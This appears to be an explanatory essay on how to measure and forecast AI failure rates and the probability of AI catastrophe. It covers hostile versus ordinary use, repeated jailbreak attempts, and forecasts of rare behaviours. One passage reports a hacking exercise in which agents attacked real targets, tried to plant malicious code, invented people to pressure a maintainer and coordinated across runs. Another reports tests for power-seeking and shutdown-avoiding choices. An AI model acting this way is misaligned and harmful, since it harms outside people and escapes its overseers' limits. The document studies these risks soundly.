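The model is the same in every row, but failures rise by half if hostile uses go from 1% to 2% of the total.

Now suppose that both kinds of use continue forever and that each use fails independently, with a chance of 0.1% if it is ordinary and 10% if it is hostile. Before any outcomes occur, Ann writes a list with one hostile use after every 99 ordinary ones, and Bob writes a list that alternates between the two kinds. Both lists contain every use exactly once. With probability 1, the limiting failure rate is 0.199% in Ann's list and 5.05% in Bob's. Carol puts the hostile uses at places 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that they become ever rarer, and her limiting rate is 0.1%. If she puts the ordinary uses at those places instead, it is 10%.

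The orderings were chosen without looking at outcomes, but the two kinds of use aren't exchangeable, so randomness fixes only the failure rate within each kind, as in the earlier example of chat and tool use. The overall rate must lie between 0.1% and 10%, and where it falls in that range depends on the mix of the two kinds, which the order determines.

The share of last month's uses that were hostile is well defined because there were finitely many uses, even if the developer can't identify every attack. To estimate next month's share, the developer has to predict how people will behave, and the model's test results don't help with that.

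The same calculation explains why a safety test and a usage log can give different failure rates for the same model. If half of the prompts in a test are attacks, the model fails about 5% of the time, 25 times as often as in a deployment where 1% of uses are hostile. Both rates are accurate for their own mix of prompts. Publishing separate rates for attacks and other prompts would be more useful, because customers could weight them by the share of attacks they expect.

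### Actions, runs and models

A hostile user can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, so the failure rate is 10% when counted per attempt and about 90% when counted per attacker.

Repeated attempts can work even if the attacker never changes the prompt, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that testing each prompt once gives the wrong classification for 7.6% of prompts. A prompt that the model refuses in the test may get a harmful answer the next time. This randomness is separate from the seed of the training run and remains after training has fixed the weights.

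The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to choose a unit for counting failures in its account of a July 2026 incident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The models were supposed to attack a simulated network, but some targeted real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

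| Model | Runs | Runs with such an action | Actions | Share of runs | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 | 20.9% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 | 2.9% | 0.06 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8.2% | 0.16 |

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8.2% of the 122 runs. Some runs contained several, so the average of 0.16 actions per run (19 actions in total) is nearly double the share of runs that went wrong. The 8.2% depends on how AISI divided its runs among the seven models. If we give each model equal weight, the average is 3.4%.

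The best unit depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to start another run wants to know the share of runs that go wrong. People who deal with the damage afterwards care about the number of actions, since each one may affect a different person.

A standard calculation for 10 failures in 122 runs gives a 95% range of roughly 4% to 15%, but it assumes that the runs were independent, and these were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says that the 19 cases came mainly from one sustained line of activity and were not separate incidents. If the first agent had behaved differently, several later runs might have gone differently too, so the range should probably be wider.

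The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. AISI therefore says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The 8.2% describes these runs, and we would need further evidence to apply it to ordinary customers' use.

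### What no failures can show

Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a single failure. Its observed failure rate is 0, but its chance of failure may well be higher. If each use fails with chance p, the probability of 3,000 passes in a row is (1 − p)^3000. To find the 95% upper bound, we look for the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

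The bound is about 0.1%. If the true chance of failure were higher, a clean result would have a probability below 5%. For other large numbers of tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound as the full formula. A bound of one in a million would require about three million clean tests.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, we should expect about 1,000 failures in a million uses. So the clean result doesn't rule out that many failures, even if every use is just like the tests.

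A 95% upper bound is not a 95% credence that the failure rate is below the bound, because a credence also depends on what someone believed before the tests. Someone who applied the principle of indifference to failure rates, initially considering all rates from 0% to 100% equally likely, would end up about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

The tests also have to be independent and representative of the deployment. Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 30 prompts, each repeated 100 times. They give good evidence about those 30 prompts, but they sample only 30 of all the prompts that people might use. Prompts that always cause a failure could make up as much as 9.5% of all those prompts at the same 95% level.

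If all 3,000 tests were ordinary uses, the 0.1% bound applies only to ordinary uses, and hostile ones might fail every time. If 1% of the uses in deployment are hostile, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1%. More ordinary tests would hardly reduce this figure, because nearly all of it comes from the untested hostile uses.

### Forecasting the worst queries

A plain test only records whether the model passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might refuse a request for instructions to make chlorine gas 9,999 times and answer it once.

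They rank the test queries by this probability and look at the most dangerous ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Q(100) is then the threshold for the worst 1% of queries, and Q(100,000) is roughly what to expect from the worst query in a deployment of 100,000. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, this threshold often follows a simple rule:

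−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest scores in the test. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks, so Q(n) rises.

For example, suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that the worst one in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst one in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. These are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so multiplying n by ten has multiplied the exponent by 2/3. If the rule continues to hold, each further factor of ten does the same:

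| One query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

The model would probably pass all 1,000 tests if it answered each query once, but a deployment of a million queries would include a query that causes a failure in about one of every 15 attempts.

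The rule has some theoretical support. The average of many independent numbers tends to follow a bell curve, and by a similar theorem, the largest of them tends to follow one of three types of curve. Jones and colleagues assume that a transformed version of the elicitation probabilities follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The theorem is about a limit, but they use it as an approximation for a finite number of queries, much as Steeger recommends.

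To test the method, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They measured the elicitation probabilities of a small sample and used them to predict the worst query in a larger one. For most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because this is quick to calculate from the model's own word probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for theirs. Underestimates are the more serious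 error for safety because they make a developer too confident.

They also forecast the probability that at least one query in a deployment causes a failure. With one answer per query, this is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. It can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a chance of one in 100,000, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. This product is the same in any order, and so is the highest elicitation probability, so the forecasts don't depend on how anyone lists the queries.

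In a second set of experiments, Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions that tell a model what kind of assistant to be. The unwanted behaviour was choosing a misaligned action in a multiple-choice question, such as one that would give the model more power or keep it from being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

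These forecasts depend on test queries and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. That was true in the experiments because one model wrote both sets from the same instruction. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt to a model and that users find new things to do with it. A test of only ordinary uses can help predict the worst ordinary use among a million, but it provides no information about hostile uses. Their forecasts also covered samples at most a thousand times the size of the test, while developers process billions of queries a day. It is plausible that the rule holds at that scale, but they haven't shown it.

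### Does making many predictions help?

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert argue that making many predictions eases the reference class problem, by comparing two forecasting programs that seem equally good. Suppose one program predicts each customer's chance of a bad failure next month from the customer's industry, and another predicts it from the tools the customer has connected to the model. Both are right on average about every group the developer has checked, but they often disagree about individual customers. The developer can then collect the customers for whom the second program predicts a clearly higher chance than the first. If the first program's average prediction for this group is 10%, the second's is 30%, and 28% of the group have a bad failure, the first program is wrong about the group by 18 percentage points.

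The disagreement itself has produced a new reference class, which exposes an error. The developer corrects the first program by adding 18 points to its predictions for this group, which reduces its average squared error. Then it looks for the next disagreement. As the squared error can't fall below zero, the process has to end, and at that point the two programs nearly agree about nearly everyone. Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 samples would be enough for the programs to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, if their squared error starts at 0.1 or less. (They leave out the constant factors in the formula, so the real number may be larger.)

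This is a good answer to the worry that large collections of predictions must be arbitrary. A developer doesn't have to choose between classifying customers by industry and by tools, because it can use the outcomes to correct both classifications. But the 5-point tolerance causes a problem when failures are rare. Suppose one program correctly gives hostile uses a 10% chance of failure and a second gives them the same 0.1% as ordinary uses. If 1% of uses are hostile, the programs disagree about only 1% of cases, so they count as agreeing under the theorem, even though the second misses about half of the expected failures.

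For the programs to agree more closely, to within 0.1 percentage points on 99.9% of cases, the same formula gives about 4 billion samples, even if we start from the small squared error that comes from predicting 0.2% for every use. That is an upper limit, so a developer may need fewer. The largest developers may have that many uses, but they would also have to find out which uses failed.

The theorem also assumes that the samples come from one fixed distribution. If neither program can recognise hostile uses, both may learn to predict a failure rate of 0.2% when 1% of uses are hostile. They would agree and be right on average. If half of the uses then became hostile, they would still agree on 0.2%, but the actual failure rate would be 5.05%.

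Roth and Tolbert don't claim to solve the problem for a single case. One of their examples is Alfred, a former boy scout from Canada who went to a rodeo where 990 of the 1,000 people hadn't paid, including one of the ten boy scouts and one of the three Canadians. The chance that Alfred didn't pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether we class him as an attendee, a boy scout or a Canadian, and there were no other Canadian boy scouts at the rodeo. A customer with an unusual combination of tools and tasks is in the same position. So is a developer about to train its largest model yet with a new recipe, because it can't collect thousands of outcomes from that recipe before deciding whether to go ahead.

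## Can a catastrophe at any future time be given a probability?

Humanity has only one history, whereas a developer that trains a bad model can train another. The probability that AI will *ever* cause a catastrophe is the probability that this one history contains such a catastrophe. An endless future causes fewer problems for this probability than for the share of some population that fails.

Reordering an endless list of deployments can change the failure rate from 1% to 50%, but the list contains a failure in either order. Likewise, whether a catastrophe happens at some time doesn't depend on how the times are ordered.

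Let P(n) be the probability that a catastrophe happens by the end of year n. Every history with a catastrophe by year 10 also has one by year 11, so P(n) never falls as n grows, and it can't exceed 1. Unlike a running share, it therefore always approaches a limit. Standard probability theory takes this limit as the probability of a catastrophe at any time:

P(ever) = lim P(n) as n → ∞

### How yearly risks add up

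Let r₁ be the risk in year 1, r₂ the risk in year 2 if year 1 was safe, and so on. To get through n years, we have to get through each of them in turn, so

P(n) = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)...(1 − rₙ)

If the risk of a catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so P(100) is about 63%. P(500) is about 99.3%, and the probability approaches 100% as the period grows. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 2%. P(ever) is then just under 2%, because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

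The two cases differ in whether the yearly risks have a finite sum. If the sum is infinite, a catastrophe has probability 1. For a yearly risk r, 1 − r is never more than e^(−r), so the chance of surviving n years is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the first n risks, and e^(−S) goes to 0 as S grows. If the sum is finite, the risks after some year add up to less than 1/2. The chance of a catastrophe after that year is then also less than 1/2, so there is a positive chance of surviving forever, provided that no earlier year had a risk of 100%.

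A falling risk isn't enough to make the sum finite. It has to fall fast enough:

| Risk in year n | By year 100 | By year 1,000,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 1% divided by n | 5.1% | 13.4% | 100% |
| 1% divided by n² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1%, halving every year | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.99% |

In the second row, it takes nearly 10^30 years for the probability to reach 50%, but it still approaches 100%.

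So the probability that a catastrophe ever happens can depend almost entirely on assumptions about the remote future. Suppose Ann and Bob both put the risk at 0.1% in each of the next hundred years, which gives 9.5% for the century. Ann thinks this risk will continue forever, while Bob thinks it will then drop to zero. Ann's probability is therefore 100% and Bob's is 9.5%, although they agree about the risk in every year that anyone alive today is likely to see.

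### A catastrophe that is certain but never due

The formula for P(ever) relies on countable additivity. The first catastrophe could come in year 1, year 2, year 3 and so on. The probabilities for the first n years add up to P(n), and countable additivity makes P(ever) equal the sum over all years, which is the limit of P(n). None of the terms is negative, so the order in which we add them doesn't change the total.

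On his website, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asked whether three statements about an atom contradict each other: it will decay at some time, it is as likely to decay on any day as on the day before, and the future is infinite. The answer depends on what the second statement means. A real radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying each day *if it has lasted until then*. With a chance of 1% a day, the probability of decay is 1% for day 1, 0.99% for day 2, 0.98% for day 3 and so on. These add up to 1, so there is no contradiction. But if, seen from the start, the atom is equally likely to decay on every day, the days are like the tickets in an infinite lottery, and countable additivity rules out giving them all the same probability.

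De Finetti allowed such a lottery. If its tickets are the years in which a catastrophe could come, each year has probability 0, but the probability that a catastrophe ever comes is 1. Someone with these credences gives probability 0 to a catastrophe in the next billion years. If none comes in that time, she will still be certain that one will come eventually, and will again give it probability 0 over the following billion years.

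Probability that isn't assigned to any particular year is harder to notice when there is less of it. Suppose Carol has 80% credence that the annual risk of catastrophe starts at 1% and halves every year, and 20% credence that a catastrophe will come in a year drawn from de Finetti's lottery, which gives each year probability zero. Her probability that a catastrophe ever happens is about 21.6%, but her probability that it happens by any given year is below 1.6%, so none of her dated forecasts would include the other 20 points. Countable additivity rules this out because it requires P(ever) to equal the sum of the probabilities that a catastrophe first happens in each year.

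Lester Dubins found another problem with dropping the rule, one that *Beyond finite additivity* calls strongly paradoxical. Suppose Carol gives a credence of 1/2 to the theory that an atom is equally likely to decay in any year, and 1/2 to the theory that it decays in year n with probability 1/2^n. If it decays in year 7, that outcome had probability 0 under the first theory and 1/128 under the second, so she becomes certain of the second theory. The same would happen for any other year, so she knows in advance that she will end up certain of a theory to which she now gives only even odds. According to *Beyond finite additivity*, a rule much weaker than countable additivity is enough to prevent this. Easwaran argues that we should accept the full rule.

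### Theories that fit the same history

Standard theory can handle an endless future if the yearly risks are given. But *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the evidence can't determine those risks for a catastrophe unlike anything before it.

Its author calls a probability canonical if it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The probability that a large asteroid will wipe us out is canonical because astronomers keep measuring orbits, and the measurements would bring people with very different initial opinions to nearly the same number.

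For AI, the essay contrasts two frameworks. Nick Bostrom compared building artificial general intelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a mocking parable in which AI is an approaching asteroid. The essay treats each framework as a programming language in which some theories about the future are shorter than others, and, like Solomonoff, it gives shorter theories more weight. Another year without a catastrophe fits theories that predict later doom and theories that predict safety equally well, so it barely changes the odds between them.

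To illustrate how much the language can matter, suppose the alarming theories give a catastrophe a probability of 90% and the reassuring ones give it 2%. In one language the alarming theories are ten bits shorter, which gives them odds of 1,024 to 1. In the other they are ten bits longer, which reverses the odds. If the evidence favours neither group, the overall probability of a catastrophe is 89.9% in the first language and 2.1% in the second.

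The author argues that the many moderate theories in between need not keep the average steady, because a change of language can make whole groups of theories longer or shorter. The invariance theorem limits how far the average can move. But even if the change of language only shifts the odds from 2 to 1 in favour of the alarming theories to 2 to 1 against, the overall probability falls from 61% to 31%.

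The mathematics behind this is uncontroversial. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes earlier work by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, who showed that any way of acting can be optimal under Solomonoff's method if one picks the language to suit it. The application to Bostrom and Yudkowsky is weaker, because nobody has written their views as programs and measured the lengths. Bostrom also doesn't commit to a probability of doom, as acknowledged in a footnote in the essay. He works out what to do for values from 1% to 99%, so the two men differ mainly about how to make the decision.

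The essay also claims that the same news can push people in opposite directions. If a new model finds many unknown security holes, one camp may conclude that AI capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, while the other expects the alarm to lead to regulation in time. The author models the gap between the camps as a random walk. If more than half of the news widens the gap, they may never agree.

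If less than half of the news widens the gap, they will agree eventually, but it may take a long time. Suppose the gap is ten bits and each piece of news moves it by one bit. Agreement then takes 50 pieces of news on average if 40% of them widen the gap, and 500 if 49% do. The conclusion depends heavily on that percentage, and the essay doesn't estimate it.

### Does ordinary evidence bear on the question?

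A reader objected with a story about aliens who see a meteor the size of the Moon heading towards their planet, which no meteor has ever hit. Calling their probability of extinction unknowable would be absurd, since they can work out from physics what will happen. The reader thinks AI is similar, because arguments about doom rely on models of algorithms, economics and politics that we can check against an enormous amount of everyday evidence. An ideal reasoner could also simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence, atom by atom.

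The author agreed about the meteor, because the aliens know how meteors work. But people disagree about how AI would cause a catastrophe. A lot of evidence doesn't help if both sides predict all of it equally well. Unlimited computing power doesn't help either, because an ideal reasoner still wouldn't know which laws to put into a simulation. Even after a perfect simulation, someone would have to decide whether the final arrangement of atoms counts as doom.

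This answer is right if the rival theories make the same predictions about the present, but the reader denies that they do. Even small differences would be enough to tell the theories apart over time. If each month's evidence favours one theory by only 6 to 5, the odds change by a factor of about 56,000 in five years. Theories about how training shapes goals, for instance, should make at least slightly different predictions about experiments that researchers can do now.

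Years without a catastrophe can also be evidence about the risk. If the yearly risk is 10% on one theory and 1% on another, twenty such years shift the odds towards the second by a factor of about 6.7. Several writers have worried that survival is biased evidence, because we couldn't have observed our own extinction. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the anthropic shadow*, argues that it isn't. But twenty years without a catastrophe can't help us choose between two theories that both place the danger after the twentieth year, which is the case the essay is about.

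The author's own remedy is for the camps to agree in advance on a precursor to catastrophe. They might agree, for example, that an AI system would first have to acquire $100 million of computing resources illicitly and on its own. They would also have to agree which way the precursor should move their estimates. If they expect it at different rates, its absence is also evidence.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives some idea of how far this can go. The project brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, and looked for developments by 2030 that would bear on their disagreement about 2100. The median pair were 22.7 percentage points apart. One of the best questions they found would close the gap by about 1.2 points on average, or about 5%. So the evidence that the participants expected by 2030 was not quite useless, but most of the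 disagreement would survive it. (Other questions might do better, and these figures rest on the participants' own guesses about how they would change their minds.)

### Can "permanent loss" have a probability?

The essay's second argument concerns the event itself. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares definitions based on extinction, loss of value, and loss of expected value. The essay uses a common definition, the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which means that there is some time after which humanity never recovers.

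No finite stretch of history can confirm that a civilisation will stay in ruins or keep flourishing. One that has been in ruins for 10,000 years might recover in the next 10,000, and a flourishing one might collapse. Extinction is simpler, because if it happens, it happens by some date. Anyone who estimates the probability by simulating futures has to stop each simulation at some point and mark it as doom or not doom, and will therefore get some futures wrong.

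The author also proves a lower limit on these errors. Halving the limit requires adding at least one bit to the program's definition of doom, and the bits needed to classify every hard case correctly are digits of a number that no program can compute. A simple definition therefore misclassifies some futures, and an elaborate one depends on choices that can't be made by calculation or from data. The author concludes that any precise percentage is an illusion.

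That doesn't follow. In endless tosses of a fair coin, no finite record can settle whether the share of heads will approach 1/2, but the strong law gives this event probability 1. Permanent loss can have a probability in the same way. Suppose a civilisation has just collapsed, its chance of recovering is 5% in the first year and halves every year after that, and any recovery lasts. The probability that it never recovers is

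(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.025)(1 − 0.0125)... ≈ 90.3%

After ten years in ruins, the chance that it will ever recover is about 0.01%. Nobody can ever prove that the loss is permanent, but an observer who knows these chances can be almost sure of it within a decade.

The general case takes two limits instead of one. Let Q(m, n) be the probability that civilisation is in ruins throughout years m to n. As n grows, Q(m, n) can only fall, so it has a limit. As m grows, that limit can only rise, so it has a limit too:

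P(permanent loss) = lim (m → ∞) lim (n → ∞) Q(m, n)

Uncomputable numbers can be probabilities too. The one in the essay is a version of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program written by coin tosses eventually finishes. No program can produce all its digits, but it is a definite number between 0 and 1. Logicians also distinguish between being definable and being computable for entire assignments of probability. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) ranks these assignments by how complicated they are to define in the language of arithmetic. Being definable in that language is a weaker requirement than being computable.

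The theorem's lower limit on errors is also very small. Each additional bit can halve it, so forty more can reduce it by a factor of about a trillion. The actual errors may be much larger, but the theorem doesn't show that they are. Someone who only wants to know whether the probability is nearer 2% or 20% can tolerate a few misclassified futures.

The remaining problem is choosing between sets of chances. Suppose the chance of recovery stays at 5% every year instead of halving. Eventual recovery then has probability 1, so the probability of permanent loss is 0 instead of 90.3%. Ten years without recovery would favour the halving chances by only about 1.5 to 1. This repeats the essay's first argument, that the evidence may not decide between theories with very different consequences. The second argument adds little except a useful warning that two people may be calculating probabilities of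 different events.

People can deal with the warning by saying which event they mean. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends specifying the event, the setting in which people use the AI, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions. It also distinguishes catastrophe from permanent loss. Humanity might recover from a catastrophe, and it might lose control of its future through gradual changes in its institutions without any catastrophe. The adversarial collaboration went further and defined "permanent" using a finite period. It counted a collapse as unrecoverable if, for a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million.

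### Questions with and without a deadline

Surveys of experts use both kinds of question. The AI Impacts survey asks AI researchers how likely they think it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or disempower it just as severely and permanently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question, which sets no deadline, and reports a median answer of 5% in 2023. The next round was run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Its median was 10% and its mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* adds that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter at or above 25%.

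These answers don't show how much of the 10% applies to this century, because one researcher may have been thinking about the next thirty years and another about all of time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a survey from May and June 2026 that did set deadlines. It asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

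| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figure for 2100 assuming rapid progress is 10%, which matches the AI Impacts survey only by coincidence. The two figures are for different events, and only the 2100 figure assumes rapid progress and has a deadline.

The dated answers don't determine the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, because they leave open the risk after 2100. If we treat the medians for rapid progress as one person's forecast, the yearly risk is about 0.2% between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1% between 2050 and 2100. If it then stays at 0.1%, a catastrophe is eventually certain, but if it halves every fifty years, the probability that one ever happens is only about 15%. Both assumptions are compatible with every figure in the table.

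A forecast of an "AI catastrophe" needs a clearly defined event as well as a deadline, because a headline could use that term for any of the events below. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If business continued as usual, they put the probability above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk.

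Public figures also give some estimates with a time span and some without. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10% to 20%, with no time span given. A constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over a century, so Hubinger may be far more pessimistic than Hinton or slightly less so, depending on the period Hinton had in mind. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives Geoffrey Irving's estimate of about 50%, with no stated time span, and Marcus Williams's reported estimate of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

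Even when an event and its deadline are clear, people's probability estimates can vary greatly with how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 750,000 times lower.

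A deadline also doesn't settle how to choose between theories. If the alarming theories give a catastrophe by 2060 a probability of 90% and the reassuring ones 2%, the two programming languages still give 89.9% and 2.1%. But in 2060 anyone still alive will know whether it happened, whereas there is no year by which we are sure to know whether a catastrophe will ever happen.
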